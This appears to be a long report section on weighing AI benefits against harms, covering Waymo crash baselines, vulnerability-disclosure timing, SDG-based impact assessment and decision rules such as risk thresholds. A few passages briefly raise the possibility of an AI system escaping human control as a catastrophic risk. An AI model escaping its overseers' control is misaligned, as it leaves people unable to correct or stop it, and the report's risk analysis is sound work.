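The human rate of 3.77 depends on how Waymo matches human drivers to its cars. Waymo estimates the human rate at 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so comparing San Francisco's driverless taxis with Phoenix's drivers would give a reduction of 66% instead of 90%. Time of day matters too. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a Waymo study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, found that people driving at the same places and times as the taxis would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. Waymo also adjusts its estimate of the human rate upward because the police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be about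 74%.

Each of these adjustments is reasonable, but a company that chooses its own baseline needs an outside check. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide one in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving driverless technology and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of them, even with the doubtful cases included. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024, while human drivers in the same areas had 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower for all such crashes and 81% lower for those with injuries.

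Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers in the San Francisco area have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's estimate for human drivers. Their area includes Oakland and other places around the city, and they don't correct for unreported crashes. They also count fewer of Waymo's own crashes. They estimate a 76% reduction in the city, compared with Waymo's 90%, so the estimated benefit is smaller but still present with a very different baseline.

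The peer-reviewed figures are older. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than among human drivers, and no type of crash that was significantly more common.

### What the crash figures leave out

Average human driving is the right baseline for calculating avoided harm, as long as that is what the taxis replace. Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that human drivers are far too low a standard, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating them doesn't make a car "safe", since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A sober, careful driver is a better standard for deciding what to require of the technology.

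Nearly half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' driverless crashes were also empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This is a benefit if the cars would otherwise have had drivers, but driving empty also adds traffic. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, so not every taxi mile replaces human driving. At Waymo's rates, 100 million miles of driverless taxis lead to 67 injury crashes. If all those miles replace human driving, they avoid 377 crashes in human-driven cars. If only 10 million do, they avoid about 38, for a net increase of about 29. The taxis break even if they replace about 18 miles of human driving for every 100 miles they drive. Waymo considers a net increase in crashes unrealistic.

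Deaths are harder to compare because they are so rare. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one per 45 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles. At the human rate, one would expect 1.1, and the chance of seeing none is:

e^(−1.1) ≈ 33%

A fleet as deadly as human drivers would therefore have had the same clean record a third of the time. Even over 271 million miles, that rate would produce only about six fatal crashes on average, and a fleet no safer than people would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths, so it combines them with serious injuries, which it reports are 95% less common. That is good evidence about ordinary crashes, but weaker evidence about the risk of a software fault that affects the whole fleet on the same day.

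Assessors can't extend Waymo's record to other companies either. Most of them publish few or no mileage figures, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead. This method covers every company that has to report crashes, but it can't show a benefit. If crashes at intersections fell from 60 to 6 and all others fell from 40 to 20, the others would rise from 40% of crashes to 77% even though their number had halved.

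Results for other driving systems can be very different. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, a free driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as the average human driver. The test conditions differed from ordinary traffic, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a driving system is safe because Waymo's is.

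### Software flaws and the race to fix them

An AI system that can find flaws in software helps both defenders and attackers. Whether it prevents more harm than it causes depends largely on whether defenders fix the flaws before attackers exploit them.

An invented example shows how much the timing matters. A flaw affects 100,000 websites. Without AI, there is a 30% chance that criminals find it first and break into 20,000 sites, so the baseline is an expected 6,000 break-ins. With AI, researchers find the flaw and publish a fix, which half of the remaining unpatched sites install each day. The fix also shows criminals where the flaw is. Once they have a working attack, they break into every site still vulnerable.

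| When criminals have a working attack | Sites they break into | Avoided break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| When the fix comes out | 100,000 | −94,000 |
| 1 day later | 50,000 | −44,000 |
| 4 days later | 6,250 | −250 |
| 5 days later | 3,125 | 2,875 |
| 7 days later | 781 | 5,219 |

The AI found the same flaw in every row. Finding it is a benefit only if criminals need more than about four days, and criminals who use AI may need less. Defenders can also change the outcome. If automatic updates fixed 90% of the remaining sites each day, only 1,000 would be vulnerable after two days.

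Such numbers are hard to get for a real flaw, because nobody can observe how soon criminals would have found it without AI. An assessor who counts the discovery of flaws as a benefit also has to count criminals' use of the same ability. Bengio and colleagues report that this use is increasingly well documented. Likewise, an estimate of cybercrime will be too high if it assumes that defenders don't use AI.

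### Errors in counting benefits

Benefits can easily be counted twice when categories overlap. Waymo's safety page lists 841 fewer crashes with injuries, 357 fewer in which an airbag opened, and 55 fewer with serious injuries or deaths. It also lists 87 fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 56 fewer involving cyclists and 36 fewer involving motorcyclists. These figures add up to 1,432, but the serious crashes and the last three groups are already included in the 841, and many crashes that open an airbag also injure someone. An assessor could make the same mistake with breast cancer by adding together the cancers found early, the deaths avoided and the savings on treatment as if they involved different women.

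Assessors also overstate a benefit when they credit AI with something people could have had without it. Many newer cars have automatic emergency braking, for example, so some of the human crashes in Waymo's baseline would disappear as people replace their old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims that allows for this, and the stronger baseline made little difference. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

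The choice of baseline can matter far more with general-purpose models, because a similar model is often already available. Suppose a new model could help security teams find 1,000 flaws a year, but they would find 900 of them with a free rival. The new model's benefit is the discovery of 100 more flaws. A developer who argues that a release adds little risk because criminals already have the rival must also subtract the benefits the rival already provides.

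Comparisons between promised benefits and measured harms are just as lopsided. If a company expects its AI to help discover a drug that would save 10,000 lives a year, that figure doesn't belong next to a count of last year's incidents. It first needs the same treatment as a risk pathway. With invented probabilities, there might be a 10% chance that the drug works, a 50% chance that it reaches patients if it does, and a 20% chance that nobody would have found it as soon without this AI:

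10,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 100 lives a year

An assessor can also make the opposite mistake by weighing a speculative catastrophe against only the benefits that a trial has confirmed. Caputo and colleagues note that some benefits, such as relief from loneliness, will be hard to quantify. An assessment can still describe them, and leaving them out amounts to counting them as zero.

### The cost of delay

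If a system prevents harm, every month before people can use it has a cost:

cost of delay = avoided harm per month × months of delay

In an update on its first 170 million miles, Waymo estimated that its cars, then driving over 4 million miles a week, were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, keeping a fleet of that size off the road for six months would lead to about 23 more such crashes. Waymo also cites a RAND study that found that releasing a system only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for a much safer one.

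Releasing a system too early can also delay its benefits, however, so a delay can be worthwhile if developers use it to find a serious fault. Teoh and colleagues describe two crashes that each shut down a driverless-car programme. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet would prevent 40 serious injuries a year but has a 20% chance of a disaster that closes it for three years. A closure would mean 120 injuries that the fleet could have prevented, so the expected loss is 0.20 × 120 = 24 injuries. Extra testing would reduce the chance of disaster to 5% and the expected loss to 6, but the fleet would prevent no injuries while it waited. A three-month delay would add 10 injuries, for a total of 16, which is lower than 24, while a six-month delay would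 add 20 and bring the total to 26. This calculation leaves out the victims of the disaster itself, and counting them would justify a longer wait.

Estimates of the harm from delay are also no more certain than estimates of the benefit. British radiographers take about 1.95 million screening mammograms a year. If the Swedish trial's 12% reduction in interval cancers is real and applies in Britain, each year without AI means roughly 410 more of these cancers. But the trial's confidence interval is consistent with a range from about 1,200 more to about 620 fewer.

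## Using the Sustainable Development Goals as a yardstick

Some of AI's benefits can be measured with counts that doctors and insurers kept before AI, such as numbers of cancers and crashes. To compare these benefits with effects on schools, incomes or rivers, an assessor needs a wider list of what matters. The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are one such list. All 193 member states of the United Nations adopted them in 2015, according to UN India's *'Shared blueprint for peace'* (2026).

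The 17 goals are broad aims, such as ending poverty and protecting the oceans. They divide into 169 targets, most due by 2030, and statisticians track each target with one or more indicators. For example, Target 3.1, under the goal of good health, is to reduce maternal deaths worldwide to fewer than 70 per 100,000 live births. Its indicators are the maternal death rate and the share of births with a skilled health worker present.

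A company that invents its own measure of social benefit is likely to pick a flattering one. Governments agreed on the Sustainable Development Goals without any AI product in mind, and the goals cover much of what people need, from clean water to fair courts. Progress toward them can also be measured. The United Nations' *With fewer than five years to 2030, a decisive final push* reports that nearly every indicator now has data, compared with half of them a decade ago. Of the 139 targets with trend data, the world is making at least moderate progress on 36%, moving too slowly on 49% and doing worse than in 2015 on 15%. These trends help set a baseline, because an indicator that was already improving would probably have kept improving without AI.

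### Counting the targets that AI could affect

*The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known study of AI and the goals. It looked for published evidence that AI could help or hinder each of the 169 targets. Its ten authors, from engineering and the natural and social sciences, served as the experts. One or more of them searched the literature on each goal, then a reviewer who had not taken part challenged the analysis until they all agreed. A single study was enough to establish a link, though nearly all targets had several.

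Vinuesa and colleagues concluded that AI could help with 134 (79%) of the 169 Sustainable Development Goal targets and hinder 59 (35%), compared with 128 and 58 in their 2019 preprint. At least 24 targets must therefore be on both lists. One is target 1.1, ending extreme poverty. AI can find poor areas in satellite images, but it may also raise the qualifications that jobs require.

Vinuesa and colleagues then weighted each link by the strength of its evidence. A study with good data and results that apply widely counted as 1, a study with data but narrower results as 0.75, anecdotal evidence as 0.5, and theory or speculation as 0.25. They gave each target the weight of its best study, scoring help and harm separately.

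| Goals | Targets | AI could help | After weighting | AI could hinder | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 82 | 82% | 77% | 38% | 25% |
| Economy | 60 | 70% | 55% | 33% | 23% |
| Environment | 27 | 93% | 85% | 30% | 12% |
| All | 169 | 79% | 71% | 35% | 23% |

Dividing the weighted figures by the unweighted ones gives the average strength of the best evidence, which is about 0.90 for benefits (71 ÷ 79) and 0.66 for harms (23 ÷ 35). But weaker evidence of harm doesn't mean the harms are smaller. As Vinuesa and colleagues point out, AI researchers and companies have an interest in publishing good results, and harms may take longer to appear.

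Using only the best study also favours targets with more studies. If each study has a 20% chance of earning the top weight, a target with ten studies has an 89% chance of getting it.

The larger problem is that a count of targets doesn't measure how large or likely an effect is. A satellite map that leads to no aid counts as much towards ending poverty as a programme that doubles people's incomes. Many of the studies took place in laboratories or used prototypes, and only a handful concerned countries without strong AI research. The paper also appeared nearly three years before ChatGPT and defines AI very broadly. One of its examples of harm to the energy and climate goals is Bitcoin's electricity use, which has little to do with AI.

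Later work has moved from what AI might do to what people do with it. *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people and their impact*, a review of 131 articles, found that uses related to health came up most often, followed by those in industry and infrastructure. These counts are closer to practice, but they still depend on what researchers chose to study. To find out how much good a particular AI system does, assessors have to measure its effect on specific targets.

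### A procedure for one AI system

An assessor can do this in seven steps:

1. Name the use, including who uses the system and where.
2. Choose the targets it is meant to help, and those it might harm.
3. Pick an indicator for each target.
4. Set a baseline without the system.
5. Estimate the change.
6. Record who gains and who loses.
7. Check for effects on other targets.

Suppose a country with few doctors wants to prevent blindness from diabetes, which can damage the back of the eye. Nurses in rural clinics will photograph patients' eyes, and an AI tool will flag those who need to see an eye doctor. In this invented example, the rural areas have 100,000 people with diabetes, of whom 5,000 need treatment. The natural yardstick is Sustainable Development Goal target 3.8, which includes access to good health care.

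The indicator is harder to choose. The official indicator for access to health care is a national index of many services, which a single eye programme would hardly change, and none of the health goal's indicators measures blindness. The assessor therefore needs a local measure, such as the number of people treated in time.

A convenient indicator can also mislead. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established, describes a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. An ordinary chatbot improved their results in mathematics practice by 48%, but students who had relied on it underperformed in later testing. A version that gave guided hints improved practice results by 127% and reduced the later underperformance. An assessor who used practice scores as the indicator for the education goal would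 have counted the ordinary chatbot as a success.

Without the tool, the country's eye doctors examine 10,000 of the 100,000 people each year and treat 360. With it, nurses can screen 60,000 people, of whom 3,000 need treatment. The tool flags 90% of those, but only 40% of the people it flags make the journey to a hospital:

3,000 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 1,080 people treated

That is 720 more than the baseline. If one in five of them would otherwise have gone blind, the tool prevents 144 cases of blindness. The country would need a comparison group to be sure that the tool caused the change.

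A perfect tool would raise the number treated only to 1,200. If buses doubled the share of patients who reach the hospital, the number would rise to 2,160 with the same AI. The panel's evidence from India fits this pattern. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people there for this disease and saved thousands from preventable blindness, but it worked alongside an existing care network that made sure patients got follow-up treatment.

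The tool also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 10% of the 57,000 people who don't need treatment, and 40% of those flagged go to hospital, 2,280 people make a long, needless trip. For a poor family, the fare and the lost day's pay may matter, so the assessor should record this cost next to the benefit.

For the sixth step, suppose that half of the people who need treatment live near towns and half in remote villages:

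| | Treated without the tool | Treated with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Near towns | 300 | 900 |
| Remote villages | 60 | 180 |
| Gap | 240 | 720 |

The number treated triples in both places, so the villages are better off, but the gap between them and the towns also triples. This is clear progress under the health goal. Under Goal 10, which is to reduce inequality, it looks like a setback, or like no change if the assessor compares ratios.

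The last step is to look for effects on other goals and targets. Patients who keep their sight may keep their jobs, which helps with the goals on poverty and work. An assessor can mention this but shouldn't count these patients again as if they were additional people who benefited. The country may also train fewer eye doctors because it has the tool, which would set back progress on target 3.c, which covers the health workforce.

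### Auditing the project behind the tool

The figures for the eye tool don't show whether patients had any say in it, or why the country chose AI over more buses. In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) propose an audit method for such questions, which they developed with Greenpeace and another non-governmental organisation. The method is meant mainly for projects that claim to use AI "for good", because the people who run them rarely explain what they mean by "good" or check whether they achieve it.

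Auditors first read the project's documents and talk to independent experts in its field. They then hold at least four interviews, two with the project's organisational lead and two with its technical lead. The interviews cover 218 questions on subjects such as the project's purpose, funding, data and energy use, and the people it might harm. Finally, the auditors rate the project on 32 criteria, using a five-step scale from green to red.

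Auditors of the eye tool would ask for a "theory of change", an account of how the project is meant to reach its goal. A team that had planned only for accurate photographs would struggle to explain how patients would reach a hospital. The audit could expose the weakest part of the programme before anyone had data on how many patients were treated.

But most of the answers in the audit come from people with an interest in a good rating, and auditors interview users and patients only where they think it necessary. A project could also earn green ratings for transparency and participation while treating no more patients than before. The audit works best as a supplement to the SDG procedure, since it covers how and why people built a system, while the procedure measures what changed. When they wrote the paper, Züger and colleagues had used the method on two projects and planned to audit 15.

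### Unequal access between countries

The gap between towns and villages in the eye example also exists between countries. The panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, finds that AI built for a specific task is already producing measurable gains in science, health, education and agriculture. Early-warning systems for hunger are one example. In 12 countries, help that arrived before a crisis let families eat better and more often, and fewer had to skip meals or sell their belongings.

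Many countries lack the resources that these gains depend on. A quarter of the world's population is offline. The United States hosts 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China hosts 15%, and the rest of the world hosts 10%. Countries can use AI without building it themselves, but those that rely on foreign models have little control over how well the models fit local needs.

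An assessor can't assume that an AI system that benefits people in one country will benefit people in another, partly because AI works well in only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia speak, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health chatbot that is safe in English could be deadly in Tigrinya.

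Local adaptation seems to help. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an assistant in one country's national health app that was right in 93% of first assessments of patients, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. In Rwanda, health workers responded well to an AI tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda. Their response doesn't show that patients' health improved, but the panel also reports better outcomes from similar support in Kenya, where the tool worked in English.

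In UN News' *'The science is here'*, the UN's technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill says that the benefits of AI go to places that already have institutions, skills and data. If he is right, AI could improve the world average on many indicators while poor countries fall further behind.

Evidence, like access, is uneven. Most studies of AI's effects come from rich, English-speaking countries, and economic studies concentrate on large firms and formal jobs. An assessor in a poor country will therefore often have to use results from a rich one, which may not apply. The panel also says that researchers can't yet tell whether time saved on single tasks will lead to economy-wide growth, or how well most AI rules work. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first full report in 2027.

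### Energy, water and climate

AI that helps with one goal can make another harder to reach. Running it takes electricity, which matters for Goal 7 on clean energy and Goal 13 on climate.

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artficial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a 2024 McKinsey estimate that data centres' electricity demand could roughly triple, from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030. AI could account for about 70% of data-centre capacity by then. If the gigawatts also refer to capacity, actual use will be lower, since data centres don't always run at full capacity.

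Data centres also need water for cooling, and saving water can require more electricity. Suppose a data centre could cool its computers with air, using 30 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, or by evaporating 180 million litres of water, using only 10 gigawatt-hours. Evaporation is better for the climate, but in a dry region it conflicts with target 6.4, which is to reduce water scarcity. A national total for water use would not show this conflict, because a litre matters far more in a desert than beside a large river.

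AI can also reduce emissions. It can help power grids shift demand to times when it is sunny or windy, cut the energy that factories use for cooling, and monitor peatlands, which store carbon. Estimates of what AI could save need the same scrutiny as other promised benefits, because a technically possible saving still depends on somebody adopting the tool.

A rebound effect may also cancel some of the saving, because greater efficiency makes an activity cheaper and people do more of it. In an invented example, a delivery company's lorries emit 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Better routes planned by AI cut emissions per delivery by 10%, and running the AI emits 5 tonnes. Lower prices then attract more customers.

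| Deliveries | Emissions from lorries | Emissions from AI | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 900 tonnes | 5 tonnes | −95 tonnes |
| 6% more | 954 tonnes | 5 tonnes | −41 tonnes |
| 12% more | 1,008 tonnes | 5 tonnes | +13 tonnes |

The AI is equally efficient in every row, so an assessor who measured only emissions per delivery would report a 10% improvement each time. The extra deliveries are worth something to the customers, so a rebound isn't simply waste, but in the last row total emissions are higher than before.

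The same can happen with AI itself. If a developer halves the electricity needed for each answer and people ask three times as many questions, total use rises by 50%. According to Schön and colleagues, Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite more efficient technology and more renewable energy. Google's growth has other causes besides AI, but the figure shows how easily growing demand can outweigh gains in efficiency.

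Schön and colleagues argue that such indirect effects deserve more attention than the electricity and water that AI uses directly. They concede that nobody can measure these effects well yet and that their report may seem pessimistic about technology because they set out to study risks. They want developers to assess a model's whole life cycle, from mining to electronic waste, and to weigh its social benefits against its environmental costs before releasing it.

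Züger and colleagues doubt that anyone can calculate whether AI as a whole helps or harms the environment, and recommend judging each case separately. The panel also finds that there is still no standard way to measure and report AI's environmental effects. Even a reliable net figure for all AI would be of little use for most decisions. A small model that monitors peatlands may save far more carbon than it emits, but a chatbot's developer can't count that saving against the chatbot's emissions.

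### What the goals leave out

The most serious omission from the goals is catastrophic risk. Some targets cover disasters and early warning of health emergencies, but none covers losing control of an AI system. The indicators mostly record what has already happened. If a new model created a small yearly chance of killing 100,000 people, no health indicator would change until the disaster occurred. A very dangerous model could therefore score very well in an assessment that relied only on the goals. Catastrophic risks need a separate estimate, which decision-makers then have to weigh against the benefits.

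The goals also cover rights unevenly. They include equality for women and access to justice, but no target mentions privacy. A government could use AI to watch all its citizens and still improve its crime figures. Vinuesa and colleagues call the goals a political compromise and recommend using them alongside the UN's human rights agreements. *Regulating artificial-intelligence applications to achieve the sustainable development goals* (Goh and Vinuesa, 2021) proposes adding an 18th goal on digital technologies. This could fill some gaps, but the member states would have to agree on it.

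That agreement is weaker than it was in 2015. *Publication of the Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026), from the UN-backed research network SDSN, reports that most countries remain committed to the goals, but that the United States, where many leading AI developers are based, now actively opposes them. SDSN expects the world to meet only 16% of the targets by 2030. The 2030 deadline is also too early for assessing slow effects. A tutoring system that children start using in 2027 may affect their earnings in 2040. Assessors can keep using the indicators after 2030, because measures such as death rates will still be useful, but they will have to choose their own time frame.

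Finally, companies can use the goals for publicity. With 169 targets to choose from, almost any product will seem to help with some of them, and a company can put those goals' colourful icons in its annual report without mentioning the rest. Measuring the effects doesn't solve this if the company picks its indicators afterwards. Suppose that a product has no effect at all, and that each indicator has a 5% chance of appearing to improve by luck. If the company checks 20 independent indicators, the chance that at least one looks like a success is:

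1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the company has to name three indicators before it collects any data, the chance falls to about 14%. It should also have to publish the results for all three and for at least one target that critics expect the product to harm.

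## Weighing benefits against risks

After assessors estimate an AI system's harms and benefits, someone must decide whether to release it and on what terms. People who agree on every estimate may still disagree about the decision because they follow different rules. Some add up the harms and benefits and pick the option with the best total. Others set a limit on risk in advance, or rule out certain outcomes whatever the benefits.

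### Net expected benefit

Cost-benefit analysis subtracts expected harm from expected benefit and favours a release if the result is positive. Shulman and Thornley's *Longtermism's Limited Role* defends it as a guide for governments and argues that it already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes such as pandemics and AI disasters. Supporters of open release often reason similarly. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) begins with the benefits of publishing a model's weights, such as outside scrutiny and a wider spread of power, and notes that they may outweigh the added risk.

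This rule completes the invented cyber example. With its safeguards working, the new model adds $10 million a year in harm from ransom attacks. Suppose it also helps companies find and fix flaws in their software, which prevents $30 million a year in other losses:

$30 million − $10 million = $20 million a year

Now suppose the model also creates a small chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, such as an attack that shuts down power grids in many countries. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected loss is $100 million, and the gain becomes a loss:

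$20 million − $100 million = −$80 million a year

If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $10 million, and the release brings a net gain of $10 million a year. The break-even point is 1 in 50,000.

### A probability that nobody can measure

No available test can distinguish between these two probabilities. A capability test can show that the model could help with such an attack, but not how often somebody would try it and succeed. Monitoring after release hardly helps either, because the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.9% at the higher probability and 99.99% at the lower one. Ruling out the higher probability with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Asking experts may not settle the question, since estimates of catastrophic risk are considered fairly close if they are within a factor of ten of each other.

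The calculation is still useful, because it shows how confident a developer would have to be. Suppose the developer considers the two probabilities equally likely:

(0.5 × −$80 million) + (0.5 × $10 million) = −$35 million a year

The higher probability dominates the average because its expected loss is much larger. For the release to break even, the developer would have to be about 89% sure that the lower probability is correct. Uncertainty about which probability is correct is therefore a reason against this release, although people often cite such uncertainty as a reason to ignore the catastrophe.

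A more cautious approach is to use the top of the plausible range, which *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes as deliberately overestimating the risk. Here, that would rule out the release. But if an event has never happened, someone can always suggest a higher figure, and few useful technologies would be approved if judged by the highest one.

It may be better to look for an option that does reasonably well at either probability. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method called Robust Decision Making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. They test each option against many possible futures instead of choosing the best one for a single forecast. Suppose the developer could offer the model only to vetted security teams. This would keep $18 million of the benefit, cause $1 million of ordinary harm, and cut the chance of catastrophe by 95%. The net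 result per year would then depend on the chance of catastrophe under full release:

| Option | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | −$80 million | $10 million | $19 million |
| Release to vetted teams | $12 million | $16.5 million | $17 million |
| No release | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Releasing the model to everyone is best only if the chance is below about 1 in 320,000. The developer can therefore make a sensible choice without knowing which of the first two columns is right.

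*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating a release as a game between a defender and an attacker. The developer can give the newest model to both, or to the defender alone for a while, which leaves the attacker one generation behind. When the researchers varied the uncertain inputs, giving defenders a head start was best in 80% to 95% of the runs, depending on the model, and the figure was highest for the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. But the game covers only attacks, and limiting the number of users may reduce the chance of an AI system escaping human control by much less than 95%.

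Whichever option a developer prefers, it should report the tail risk separately. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains two measures that banks use. Value-at-Risk is the loss that a bank expects, with a given confidence such as 99%, not to exceed. Conditional Value-at-Risk is the average loss in the cases beyond that point. If ordinary harm in the cyber example is always $10 million a year, the 99% Value-at-Risk is $10 million at either probability of catastrophe, because the catastrophe lies entirely in the worst 1% of years. The average loss in those years is about $10 billion at the higher probability and $1 billion at the lower one. Conditional Value-at-Risk is therefore a much better warning, though it still depends on the unknown probability.

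### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a level of risk, fixed in advance, above which a specified response is required. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguish it from a capability threshold, which concerns only what a model can do. Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year for each plant, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

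Between two such limits, many regulators require operators to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A safeguard that costs $3 million and prevents $2 million of expected harm would fail a cost-benefit test, but operators would probably still have to adopt it under this principle. Critics find the principle vague and say it can stifle innovation.

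The main advantage of a threshold is that a company can't look at its results and then decide that they are acceptable. Thresholds for different dangers can also use the same unit, such as expected deaths, which helps companies spend their safety budgets where they prevent the most harm. And they leave developers free to choose how to reduce the risk.

However, the strictness of a risk limit depends on what it covers. If a limit of one in a billion applies to each conversation and people hold a billion conversations a day, it allows about one case of harm daily. Companies could also stay under a limit by dividing a risk into smaller pieces. Ten independent pathways that each stay just under a limit of 1 in 100,000 add up to a risk of nearly 1 in 10,000. American regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, but replaced them with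 a combined limit of 100 in a million.

Nor is there a standard number that AI regulators could copy. Many industries use 1 in a million a year for the death of an individual. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Some regulators are deliberately stricter about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limits fall as follows:

| Deaths in one accident | Highest acceptable chance a year | Expected deaths a year at the limit |
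|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

A rule based on net expected benefit would put the same number in the last column of all three rows. The Dutch rule instead allows a tenth as many expected deaths each time accidents become ten times as large.

Setting a threshold doesn't make the probability measurable. If a regulator set the limit in the cyber example at 1 in 50,000, nobody could tell whether the model exceeded it, and the developer would have a strong incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that thresholds inform decisions without determining them. Developers would start with an acceptable level of risk, work out which capabilities would raise the risk above it, and test for those capabilities. A breach might require the company to notify its board or a regulator,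 or to run further tests, rather than automatically cancel the release. Thresholds could play a larger part in decisions as risk estimates improve.

### Settling harms first

Koessler and colleagues want regulators to consider benefits when they choose a threshold, and to set looser limits for more useful technologies. In June 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the conclusions of a meeting on risk tiers, which are bands of expected harm, each with set responses. Experts from government, industry, universities and civil society discussed whether to go further than Koessler and colleagues propose.

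The memo by Caputo and colleagues describes how assessors could place a system in a tier according to its risks, then consider whether its benefits justify weaker safeguards, or even releasing it despite high risk. The second step would account for what people lose when a developer withholds a system.

The experts judged that benefits are still too diffuse and uncertain to compare soundly with risks. Even a reliable estimate of the benefits might not help, because it isn't clear how to weigh economic growth, which probably makes most people's lives longer and better, against the expected deaths from a terrorist attack. The memo therefore advises concentrating on harms until risk management is mature enough to set clear thresholds and make the comparison. It also recommends safety buffers that grow with the severity of the risk.

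This order has a practical advantage, because a company can't offset a specific danger with a vague promise to cure cancer. But leaving benefits out still implies a judgment about how to weigh them against risks. Suppose a regulator blocks the model in the cyber example even though everyone accepts that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000. The regulator gives up $20 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $10 million, and so treats a dollar of catastrophic loss as at least twice as bad as a dollar of ordinary loss. There may be good reasons for that, but the regulator should state them.

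The memo's argument is also weaker for systems whose benefits are well documented, because there is little reason to postpone counting those benefits. The Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, for example, provides far better evidence than anyone has about AI catastrophes.

### Scoring on several criteria

Some decision-makers avoid a common unit altogether. In multi-criteria analysis, which Ziosi and colleagues list among the standard techniques, they score each option on several criteria and then weight the scores. An invented example compares the two kinds of release, with scores out of 10:

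| | Benefits | Fair access | Protection from catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Release to vetted teams | 6 | 3 | 8 |

If benefits count for 50%, fair access for 20% and protection for 30%, releasing the model to everyone scores 6.6 and vetted release scores 6.0. Swapping the weights for benefits and protection puts vetted release ahead, 6.4 to 5.4.

The method makes disagreements about values visible, and it can include things that have no price. However, a company that chooses the weights after seeing the scores can get almost any result it wants. A high score for benefits can also make up for a very low score for safety. Ziosi and colleagues note that such techniques are largely untested for frontier AI.

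### Absolute limits

Some people think certain outcomes are unacceptable whatever the benefit. Touzet and colleagues studied nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilities with firm guarantees. Aircraft makers, for example, must show that a plane can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. Bank regulators run stress tests that assume a fixed, severe recession. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, requires measurements and test results for certification and doesn't accept probabilities, because nobody can verify them.

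Touzet and colleagues want a similar mix for AI. They argue that some harms are so severe that their probability "must" be zero, and that developers should have to prove that it is. Jackson and colleagues trace such "red lines" to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit a danger instead of managing it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* uses "intolerable" more broadly, including for large-scale discrimination. It recommends setting "good, not perfect" limits soon instead of waiting for precise ones.

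Touzet and colleagues concede that nobody can provide such proof for today's AI. Nuclear engineers can list the worst credible accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe, and show that a reactor would survive each one. A similar list for a general-purpose model would have gaps, as fault trees do. Some of the worst outcomes, such as losing control of an AI system, are impossible to test directly. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for urgent research into provably safe AI systems.

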